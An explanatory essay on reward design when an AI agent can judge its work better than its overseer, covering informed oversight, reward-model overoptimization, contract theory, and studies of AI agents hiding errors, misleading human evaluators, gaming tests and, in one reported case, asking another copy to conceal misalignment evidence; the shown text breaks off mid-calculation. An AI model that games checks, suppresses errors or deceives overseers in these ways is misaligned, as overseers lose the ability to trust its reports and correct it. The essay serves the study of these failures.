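# Reward design when an AI system judges output quality better than its overseers

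## When an AI system knows more about its work than its overseer

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Much of it concerns the scores used in training. Developers train an AI system (the agent) partly by having an overseer (a person, a team or a weaker model) score its outputs. The score serves as the reward, the number that training pushes the agent to increase. An agent can often judge an output better than its overseer can. Hidden quality is the part of an output's real quality that the agent can estimate and the overseer cannot. The score cannot reflect hidden quality, so when an output looks better than it is, training rewards the agent for how good it looks to the overseer.

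Suppose a coding agent maintains the software for a discussion forum. A user reports that exporting a thread crashes if the person who started it has since deleted their account. The agent traces the crash to a permission check that looks up the missing account, and it writes a three-line patch that skips the check in such cases. The export works again and every visible test passes. But while working on the fix, the agent read another file that makes it fairly clear that the same check keeps private threads private. With the patch in place, anyone can export a private thread whose author has deleted their account. The overseer, a developer with other patches waiting, sees the passing tests and the short change and estimates a 95% chance that the patch is sound. The agent, given what it read, estimates 30%. The agent could instead have repaired the check. That patch would touch four files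 and take longer to follow, and the overseer would give it an 85% chance of being sound, while the agent would give it 95%.

Patches often pass their tests and still fall short. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written patches that pass SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects. The estimate is based on reviews of 296 contributions by four maintainers from three projects, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their patches, and a maintainer may reject code that works. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), 221 of the 644 patches that passed the functional tests (34.3%) failed a second suite, which checks constraints drawn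 from code review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises treating a passing patch as a hypothesis about correctness.

The agents may not have suspected these faults. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending the same software, the work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's own last test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) found that even when an agent ran the module containing the hidden tests and took the result as a pass, 28% of the patches failed. An agent may be able to tell more than its own tests show, but it is still an assumption that the forum agent's 30% is well founded, and current agents meet that assumption on some tasks and not on others.

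### How a score becomes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the agent, a neural network, produces an output for a task and receives a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make outputs with better-than-average rewards more likely. Suppose the reward is the overseer's estimate, and the agent attempts the forum fix eight times, using the quick patch five times and the thorough one three times. The average reward is about 0.91. Each quick patch scores about 0.04 above that and each thorough patch about 0.06 below, so the update, which doesn't use the agent's 30% figure, makes the quick patch more likely next time.

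People are too slow to score every output of a long training run, so developers collect a smaller number of human judgements, often about which of two outputs is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from AI feedback when another AI model supplies the judgements. Neither method removes the overseer's blind spots. If developers miss this kind of leak, a reward model trained on their judgements will give leaking patches high scores. Getting a high reward without doing what the reward's designers intended is called reward hacking, and experiments have produced it many times.

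Automated tests, the other usual source of reward for code, also miss some defects. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) corrected single false claims in the reasoning of coding agents and let the agents revise their patches. The revised patch contained the fix that the correction called for in 162 of 182 replays, but it passed more tests in only 34. Sometimes other defects remained, and sometimes the tests never exercised the repaired behaviour, as with a permission bypass in the forum software NodeBB. An agent rewarded by those tests would have received no reward for fixing the bypass.

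### The informed oversight problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed the general problem in 2016 and called it informed oversight. Agent A receives a task x and produces an output y. Overseer B inspects y and returns a score B(y), and training pushes A to raise that score. B cares about the real utility U(x, y), which for the forum patch might be 1 if the patch is sound and 0 if it leaks. The problem is to find a scoring method under which A earns the highest score by trying its hardest to maximize U.

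jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, states the condition for success: B(y) must be an efficient estimate of U relative to A. "Efficient" has roughly the sense it has in finance, where a price is efficient if traders cannot predict which way it is wrong. Write E_A for an expectation that uses everything A can tell. The condition is then

E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(x, y)] for every output y that A could produce.

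If the condition holds, the output with the highest expected score also has the highest expected utility, so A gains nothing by pursuing one at the expense of the other. B can still misjudge many patches, as long as A cannot predict which ones and in which direction. A uniform error is also harmless, because subtracting 0.1 from every patch's score leaves their order unchanged. The forum developer's errors, however, are harmful. A expects the quick patch to have a score of 0.95 and a utility of 0.30, and the thorough patch to have a score of 0.85 and a utility of 0.95. The quick patch's expected score is therefore 0.10 higher, but its expected utility is 0.65 lower.

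We can say that an agent "knows" something without assuming it has anything like a human mind. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* allows several ways of ascribing beliefs to a computation. One is to ask it. Another is to see how its output depends on the facts. If a program returns 1 for the number 113327 and would have returned 0 had that number been composite, then in a usable sense the program knows that 113327 is prime. The essay also gives a test for who is better informed. An overseer's beliefs dominate an agent's if an onlooker who heard both would go with the overseer's on every question. An onlooker who heard the developer's 95% and the agent's 30%, and knew which files each had read, would side with the agent, so the developer's beliefs do not dominate the agent's.

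An overseer who is more able than the agent can still misjudge its work if the agent has a relevant fact that the overseer lacks. Christiano gives the example of original art. Suppose the task is to produce an original painting, and the overseer is a better painter and critic than the agent. The agent, which has trained on a vast number of pictures, produces a close copy of an obscure one. The overseer has never seen the source and cannot tell from the painting itself that it is a copy, so scores it as original. If the agent had looked the picture up in an external memory, the overseer could check the record of what it consulted. If the network has memorised the picture in its weights, there may be no such record.

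### Where the gap comes from

The overseer in the art case did not see what mattered, and neither did the forum developer, who never opened the second file. Tests can also miss what matters. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a reviewing system that was given a patch to the web framework Django and a test generated for the review. The test failed on the old code and passed on the patched code, which was grounds to accept the patch, but the official test suite rejected it. The generated test had covered one of the official failures but not the rest of the required behaviour.

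*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models an AI system that has inspected a situation its human supervisor cannot directly assess. In the model's region of avoidable harm, the system privately knows that its proposed action is harmful, and a shutdown would help, but the human trusts her prior estimate and declines to step in. Tong attributes the loss to the lack of credible communication between the two. So even if the forum agent had the fact, the developer would still need a reason to believe its report.

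An overseer can also observe everything and still miss the fault. Christiano later gives the example of an agent that defends a computer network and earns a high reward whenever its owner concludes that no attack took place. The owner may watch every bit that crosses the network and learn almost nothing, because a harmful sequence can look just like a harmless one. The agent therefore earns the same reward for disabling the alarms as for stopping the attackers. Showing the owner the agent's training data might not help, because the agent's skill consists of regularities that training extracted from that data, and a person reading the same data may not find them.

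In other cases the overseer could understand the work, but doing so would take too much time or money. The developer could find the leak by building a test forum, deleting some accounts and trying every export, but that would take until evening and leave the rest of the queue untouched. In training, the expense recurs with every output the overseer scores. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the agent, scoring more than one output in ten makes oversight the larger expense. jessicat gives purer cases of work that is easy to produce and hard to check. In one, an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over only part of its grid. Even an overseer who is better at Sudoku cannot readily tell whether the fragment belongs to any solution, because most of the solutions it finds will not match the fragment. With a one-way function, which is easy to compute and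 practically impossible to reverse, checking takes more computation than any budget allows.

Overseers in these cases need different kinds of help. Access to the agent's records helps an overseer who did not see the second file, but does little for one who cannot interpret network traffic. The remedy also depends on whether a short proof can show that work is good or only that it is bad, a distinction made in a comment under Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of jessicat's entry. The Sudoku agent can prove its fragment good by showing the whole grid, and an overseer can easily reward it for doing so. An agent whose pictures must contain no concealed messages can give a short proof that a picture contains one, but not that a picture is clean. Software faults are mostly like concealed messages. One exported private thread would prove the quick patch bad, but no single demonstration would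 prove the thorough patch good. The agent holds the damaging evidence, and a reward based on the overseer's impression gives it no reason to hand that evidence over.

### Refusing what the overseer does not understand

The overseer could give a low score to any work it does not understand. If the developer understands every patch that earns a high score, including its consequences, those patches have no hidden quality for the agent to exploit. A critic proposed this to Christiano in a forum exchange, and accepted that the rule would hold the agent to the overseer's level. Christiano objected that an overseer who insists on understanding can never take an action that works well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and will lose ground to others who do take it. He thought that regularities of this kind, which people can use without knowing why they hold, are important to how people manage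 to act sensibly at all.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. Its users can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse, which would mean "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". He says competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, but adds that without it the problem might still be a third as large, since people would want the benefits soon.

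The critic suggested two less demanding versions of the rule. In the first, the agent explains its reasons and the overseer uses the explanation as a hint. Christiano answered that overseers sometimes need a hint about why an action is bad, and that some of what an agent learns from its data is too intricate for hints to convey. In the second, the overseer ignores reasons and judges only results. The original problem then returns, because the agent may know why a result that looks good, such as the working forum export, is not.

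There is a further difficulty, which makes the rule less safe than it sounds. Work does not divide neatly into what an overseer understands and what it does not, because any action has some consequences that the overseer grasps and others that it misses. The developer would say, sincerely, that the three-line patch is perfectly clear. A cautious reviewer would be likelier to refuse the four-file repair, which is the better one. Another participant in the exchange made the adversarial version of the point: a capable agent could search for harmful plans that come with an ordinary explanation, and a rule against confusing work would let those through. Refusal is safe to the extent that the overseer's sense of having understood is accurate, and expensive even then. (*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* tries another way out, with rare detection and a penalty scaled up to match.)

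### Rewards and contracts

The developer would have much the same problem with a hired programmer. Economists call it the principal–agent problem, and *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* describes how it resembles AI alignment. In both, one party wants another to try to do what the first party wants. Economists address the problem with contracts, which set in advance how payment depends on what the overseer can observe. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracts* (2019), compare reward functions to contracts that leave cases out. A reward function may be accurate for the circumstances its designer thought about and wrong for others.

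The comparison is useful, but a reward and a contract act on an agent in different ways. A contract motivates someone who already has preferences, such as for money or reputation, and who can see how the terms affect them, but it doesn't change those preferences. A training reward changes the agent itself. After the update, the forum agent's network produces the quick patch more often, and the agent doesn't have to want a score of 0.95 or represent the fact that scores exist. It also doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because the training process searches over behaviours and reinforces the ones that score well. What the agent can distinguish still matters, because if the network separates faults that reviewers catch from faults they miss, training can make the agent's behaviour depend on that distinction.

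Which description fits depends on who the agent is. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the agent is the provider that chooses which model does the work. The provider is a firm with costs and profits, so a contract applies to it in the ordinary way. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the language model itself as the agent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) adds that, once a model's training is over, a contract is an incentive only if the model's policy can act on it. Economists can usually take this ability for granted. A promised bonus for admitting faults does nothing if the model behaves the same without it, and the paper proposes measuring this responsiveness instead of assuming it.

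Training does not require the agent to respond to promises, but applying contract theory to it requires a different assumption, that training will find the agent's best response. Contract theory predicts what an agent will do if it picks the best available response to the terms, but training only moves a network towards higher reward, from wherever it starts and through the outputs it happens to try. If the forum agent never attempts the thorough patch, it will never receive a reward for thoroughness, however well designed that reward is.

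## What training on the overseer's opinion produces

Training favours some outputs only because the overseer overrated them, so the agent learns some of her mistakes even if she is unbiased. How much harm this does depends on the kind of mistake.

### Selecting on a noisy score

Let an output's score be S = q + e, where q is its quality and e is the overseer's error. Suppose that q and e are independent, and that both follow the same normal distribution with mean zero. An output with a score of 2 could owe it to any pair of q and e that adds up to 2. Nothing in the setup favours one term over the other, so on average each contributes half:

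E[q | S] = S/2.

Half of any gain in score is therefore error. If q and e each have a standard deviation of 1 and the overseer picks the highest-scoring of eight outputs, the winner scores about 2.0 on average, but its quality is only about 1.0. An overseer who saw quality directly would have picked an output with a quality of about 1.4. With a hundred outputs, the winner scores about 3.5 and its quality is about 1.8.

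*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula for normal errors. Quality's share of the gain in score is Var(q)/(Var(q) + Var(e)), where q is quality and e is the error. If the errors have three times the variance of quality, the share is a quarter. The share is always positive, so in this model harder selection always yields better work, but the improvement is smaller than the scores suggest.

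That reassurance disappears if very large errors are common enough. Suppose the overseer judges 999 patches in 1,000 perfectly and overrates the other one by 20 points because something odd in it confuses her. If she accepts only patches that score above 10, nearly all of them will be ones she misjudged, because almost no patch is good enough to earn that score. Their average quality will be the same as if she had picked at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger. If such errors are independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then raising the acceptance threshold eventually brings expected quality back to the average. If the errors instead have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected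 quality grows without bound as the threshold rises.

Developers usually restrain training by penalising the agent for departing from its original behaviour. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the old and new agents are to produce each output. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. An agent can behave as before almost all the time and, with a probability of about c/t, produce an output that scores above t. Its average reward rises by roughly c, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. When they examined two open reward models, they mostly found light tails, and they found only small gains when they searched for token sequences with extreme scores. But their guarantee for light tails also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they think is probably not true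 of real errors.

Errors are not independent of quality when the agent can choose them. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.75 because shortcuts tend to be both worse and easier to approve. The slope of expected quality against score is then (Var(q) + Cov(q, e))/Var(S) = (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25, so expected quality falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. The forum agent's two patches follow the same pattern, since the one that leaks private threads scores higher.

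The agent may also have limited effort to divide. If an hour of testing adds two points to the score and an hour of tidying the code's appearance adds three, training favours tidying. Contract theory suggests weaker incentives in this kind of case. An agent rewarded on its self-grade can raise its reward most easily, by writing a higher number.

### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimization against an imperfect score continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two outputs the gold model preferred. They optimized GPT-3 language models against these smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language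 model writes n outputs and the reward model picks one.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and R for the gain in gold score, they found that these curves fit well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much early optimization helps and β how quickly the help wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization.

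Independent normal errors cannot make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, even past the point where length helps. They didn't think their language models were capable of actively manipulating the reward model, so the study supports an explanation based on selection without intent. Because the gold model was correct by definition, the study leaves out an error that matters a great deal here, which is that real people can prefer an output that only appears to be what they want.

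Would more human judgements help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normal:

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of true reward among responses, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Because of the logarithm, adding comparisons raises the limit slowly. Ignoring the constants, doubling it requires raising M to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and a curve of this form fitted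 the results closely.

Even this assumes comparisons that are at worst noisy. More of them would not correct an overseer who systematically prefers leaking patches.

### When the overseer sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an overseer whose mistakes have a specific cause. The agent sees the full state of the system it works on, while the overseer sees only observations, such as a log file. A sequence of states s has a true return G(s), the total reward she would assign if she could see everything. She actually sees O(s), forms a belief B about which sequences could have produced it, and judges the work by the average return under that belief:

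G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over the possible sequences s′.

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback treats the overseer's judgements as if she had seen everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule by which the agent chooses actions. Let J(π) be the policy's average true return and J_obs(π) the average return the overseer believes occurred. Training pushes the agent towards the policy with the highest J_obs.

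Her belief can be too high or too low. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which she overestimates the return, counting zero whenever she does not, and let E⁻(π) be the corresponding average for underestimates. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J than the reference. The agent corrects her pessimism, but at a cost that makes the real outcome worse.

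The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If a policy π* maximizes J but not J_obs, and a policy π_obs maximizes J_obs but not J, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. This follows because J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻ for every policy. Since π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, it must have a larger E⁺ − E⁻. It therefore has a higher E⁺ (deceptive inflation), a lower E⁻ (overjustification) or both.

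In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add the instruction `2> /dev/null`, which discards error messages but keeps the success message. The overseer dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts a further r points. If the log shows only the driver installation, she cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error. The probability she assigns to the hidden failure is p_H.

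Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5.

| What the agent does after the drivers | True return J | Return she believes, J_obs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A visible failure has a total of −4. A hidden failure has a true total of −5, but it produces the drivers-only log, which she values at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, because hiding them looks best to her even though showing them is better.

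Hiding has the higher J_obs whenever p_H < 5/(5 + r), which is 5/6 with these numbers. The overseer could therefore be 80% sure that a bare log conceals a failure and still reward the agent for producing that log.

Greater suspicion can cause the other failure, overjustification. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten and p_H is 0.9. The best policy is now to stop after installing the drivers, which has a true return of 1, against −2.5 for trying CUDA openly. But stopping leaves the bare log that the overseer distrusts, and she values it at −4.4. She prefers the open attempt because it shows that the agent isn't hiding anything, so the agent learns to try an installation that fails nine times in ten.

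Lang and colleagues also tried telling the learning algorithm how the overseer forms her beliefs, so that it could correct for them. The algorithm then found the best policy in three of four test cases, but in the case shown in the table it still learned to hide errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the algorithm cannot infer from her feedback how she values success with suppression and success without it separately.

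Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. An agent can deceive in this sense without thinking about anyone's beliefs, for example by following a fixed rule that always adds `2> /dev/null`. Evidence of deliberate deception would have to show that the agent chose an action because of the false belief it would create. The theorem doesn't assume that agents choose actions this way, so it supports the view that training can select deceptive behaviour without intent.

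### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on real people. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that people usually judge programs with a few simple tests.

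Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork evaluated the answers to the questions, and 10 engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs. They had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program, and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. They approved the trained model's outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but correctness barely changed.

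| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence. Their programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, and still made more mistakes. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

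Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these figures in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. In their ICLR Blogposts article, they add that they don't dispute the general point that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The incentive is therefore better supported than the size of the effect in the table.

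Wen and colleagues call the behaviour unintended, meaning that the developers did not intend it. They did not test whether the models intended it, so their results, if they hold up, are evidence only that training selected for the behaviour.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Developers of leading models rarely disclose how they train them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that this makes it impossible to isolate what reward optimization contributed to those models' behaviour. Researchers can isolate it in smaller open models. For *Countdown-Code* (2026), they trained models on a gameable score and used the true score only for evaluation. Most off-the-shelf models showed little tendency to hack. But after fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed hacking, hacking usually increased sharply during later reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B was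 an exception and hardly hacked.

*SimHack* (2026) finds that a model's initial rate of hacking does not determine when hacking takes over. The same starting model can follow different paths if researchers change the order of the tasks, the number of attempts or the learning rate. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b "character training", based on assigned rules or values, and then trained it on coding tasks that it could hack. They tested it on problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by gaming the tests. The character training did not prevent hacking. These experiments support selection as the explanation for hacking, because they trace it to the training data and the reward without assuming that the model plans to deceive anyone.

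A larger model family provides similar but weaker evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with additional reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The survey calls the comparison suggestive and warns against pooling hacking rates from different tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how widely these rates can vary. OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, but hacking was more than 43 times as common on another, where the model could see the whole scoring function.

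When METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer the scoring system had already computed and returned it. The program also disabled the mechanism the scorer needed to measure its real running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its hacks did follow the user's intention.

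Instructions not to cheat made little difference on one task that METR examined more closely. Even when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 attempts.

If o3's answers reflect what it could tell while it was working, ignorance of what the user wanted cannot explain the graphics-processor hack. But o3 usually described its hacks openly in its output and written reasoning, which would be surprising if it were trying to create a false belief. METR thinks that reinforcement learning rewarded this kind of behaviour in training and that the behaviour carried over to METR's tests, where the model received no reward. The study is therefore evidence that training can select for behaviour the model can recognise as unwanted. Where a judge gives the reward, METR expects the model to behave similarly by learning to convince the judge that its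 response is good.

METR (2026) reported in June that cheating had made it difficult to measure what a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

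| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its task suite. The estimate also depends heavily on which successes the evaluators recognise as cheating, so METR, like an overseer, could be misled by cheating it failed to recognise. METR believed that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI shared.

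The cheating rate alone does not show deliberate deception. But METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, and in some incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Such concealment is hard to explain without referring to what someone else might find out, so it is the strongest evidence of deliberate deception among these studies. However, it comes from selected incidents, some of which METR knew about only from OpenAI, and it does not establish how often the model deceives or whether the same reasoning led it to cheat on the coding tasks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

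METR was somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour was so easy to see, since worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. METR would worry more about a future model that displayed much less bad behaviour, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection.

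## What contract theory says about paying for quality that cannot be seen

An employer who pays people for what she can see has the same problem, and economists have spent decades studying what she should do instead. They distinguish hidden action from hidden information. With hidden action, she cannot observe what the worker does, such as how carefully he checks a repair. With hidden information, she can observe what he does but lacks a fact that he has, such as how hard the job is. Hidden quality has features of both. The forum developer can read all three lines of the quick patch, but she lacks the information the agent found in the second file. She also can't tell how hard it looked for such files, which is a hidden action.

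### Adding another signal

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asks what else an employer should look at when results are a poor guide to effort. A worker chooses an effort a. Effort and luck together produce a result x, which the employer sees. She may also see a further signal y, such as a supervisor's report. Holmström's answer, which economists call the informativeness principle, is that making pay depend on y can benefit both parties if and only if y carries information about effort that x does not. The signal is useless when the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two factors:

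f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Effort appears only in h, and h does not depend on y, so someone who already knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose machine can fail in a part he looks after or in a part he can't control. Finding out which part failed improves the contract, because the employer can then pay him more when the failure was outside his control.

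The signal can be very noisy and still help, provided it costs nothing to collect and use. Suppose the forum developer has a crude scanner that flags 60% of leaking patches and 40% of sound ones. The agent estimates that the quick patch has a 30% chance of being sound and the thorough one 95%, so it expects the scanner to flag the quick patch 54% of the time and the thorough one 41%. If each flag deducts one point of reward, the quick patch's average reward falls from 0.95 to 0.41 and the thorough patch's from 0.85 to 0.44, which puts the thorough patch slightly ahead. Running the visible tests again would not help, because the developer already knows the results.

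The penalty has to be at least about 0.77 points per flag, or the quick patch will still score higher. Holmström's employer can calculate such a threshold because she knows how likely each signal is at each level of effort, whereas the forum developer thinks the quick patch is almost certainly sound.

Most of Holmström's paper assumes that the worker knows no more than the employer when he chooses his effort. The forum agent, however, learned about the leak after taking on the task but before choosing a patch. Holmström also considers this order of events and finds that the principle still holds, except in special cases that any small change to the problem would remove. His proof also relies on comparing the worker's chosen effort with slightly higher or lower effort, whereas the forum agent was choosing between wholly different patches. *The informativeness principle without the first-order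 approach* (2018) gives a revised condition that accounts for such larger differences.

### Paying for polish

A new signal is less useful if the agent can improve it by neglecting something else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In its best-known example, a teacher paid for test scores may drill pupils in the skills the test covers and stop encouraging curiosity and clear writing.

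Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. If the worker does some of both, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The C terms describe how effort on one task changes the cost of further effort on the same task or the other one. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra hour of measured work, so the numerator is the value of that hour minus the value of the work it displaces. If a measured hour is worth 1, an unmeasured hour is worth 3 and each measured hour displaces half an unmeasured one, the numerator is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The employer should then penalise the measured work, even though she values it. The denominator weakens the incentive when the worker dislikes risk (r) or the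 measurement is noisy (σ²). If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate of pay goes up.

The effect is strongest when the agent doesn't mind how it divides its hours between tasks. Suppose such an agent will work on a patch for ten hours for a flat fee. The score depends on the hours spent on polish (p), such as tidying the code and writing a clear summary, but not on the hours spent on correctness (c), such as tracing what else the permission check protects. Let the patch be worth c × (2 + p), so that it has some value without polish but none without correctness.

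If the overseer pays a flat fee, she can ask for the split she wants. The best split is six hours of correctness and four of polish, which gives a patch worth 6 × 6 = 36. If she adds even a small bonus for each hour of polish, the worker spends all ten hours on polish and the patch is worth nothing. Holmström and Milgrom prove that in a case like this the flat fee beats every bonus proportional to measured performance, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They suggest that this is why contracts for remodelling a home seldom reward finishing on time. The owner can easily measure lateness but can't measure attention to detail, so the builder would spend less time on detail in order to finish sooner.

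Real workers rarely switch so completely. Suppose instead that the agent habitually splits its time six to four, and that moving d hours away from correctness causes it discomfort equal to d²/2. A bonus of w per hour now moves w hours away from correctness, and the patch is worth 36 − w². A bonus of 1 lowers the patch's value by one point, a bonus of 3 lowers it by nine, and a bonus of 6 reduces it to zero. Holmström and Milgrom conclude more generally that incentives for one activity should be weaker the harder it is to measure the others that compete for the same attention.

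Pay is also only one of the employer's tools. She can forbid distractions, and Holmström and Milgrom find that she should do so most strictly where she can't measure the work that matters. They argue that a salesperson on commission can have more freedom to run personal errands than an official on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work. The employer can also divide the tasks, giving the easily measured ones to a worker with strong incentives and the rest to a worker with weak ones. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes his career as a move from models of pay for performance towards this broader view, in which firms make extensive use of tools other than money.

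A developer could copy these measures by barring a coding agent from editing the tests, or by having one model speed up the code while another, with weaker incentives, reviews permissions. The flat fee is harder to copy. It works because the worker in Holmström and Milgrom's model will do some work without a bonus and will follow instructions about how to spend the time. But a training process that gives every output the same reward teaches the agent nothing, so the agent keeps whatever habits it already had.

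### Weaker incentives in training

The penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence, described earlier, is the nearest thing in training to a weak bonus. Training then maximises the average score minus λ times the divergence from the original agent, called the reference model. The best policy under this rule multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The forum agent started out choosing the quick patch five times in eight, or 62.5% of the time. With its scores of 0.95 and 0.85, full optimisation gives these results:

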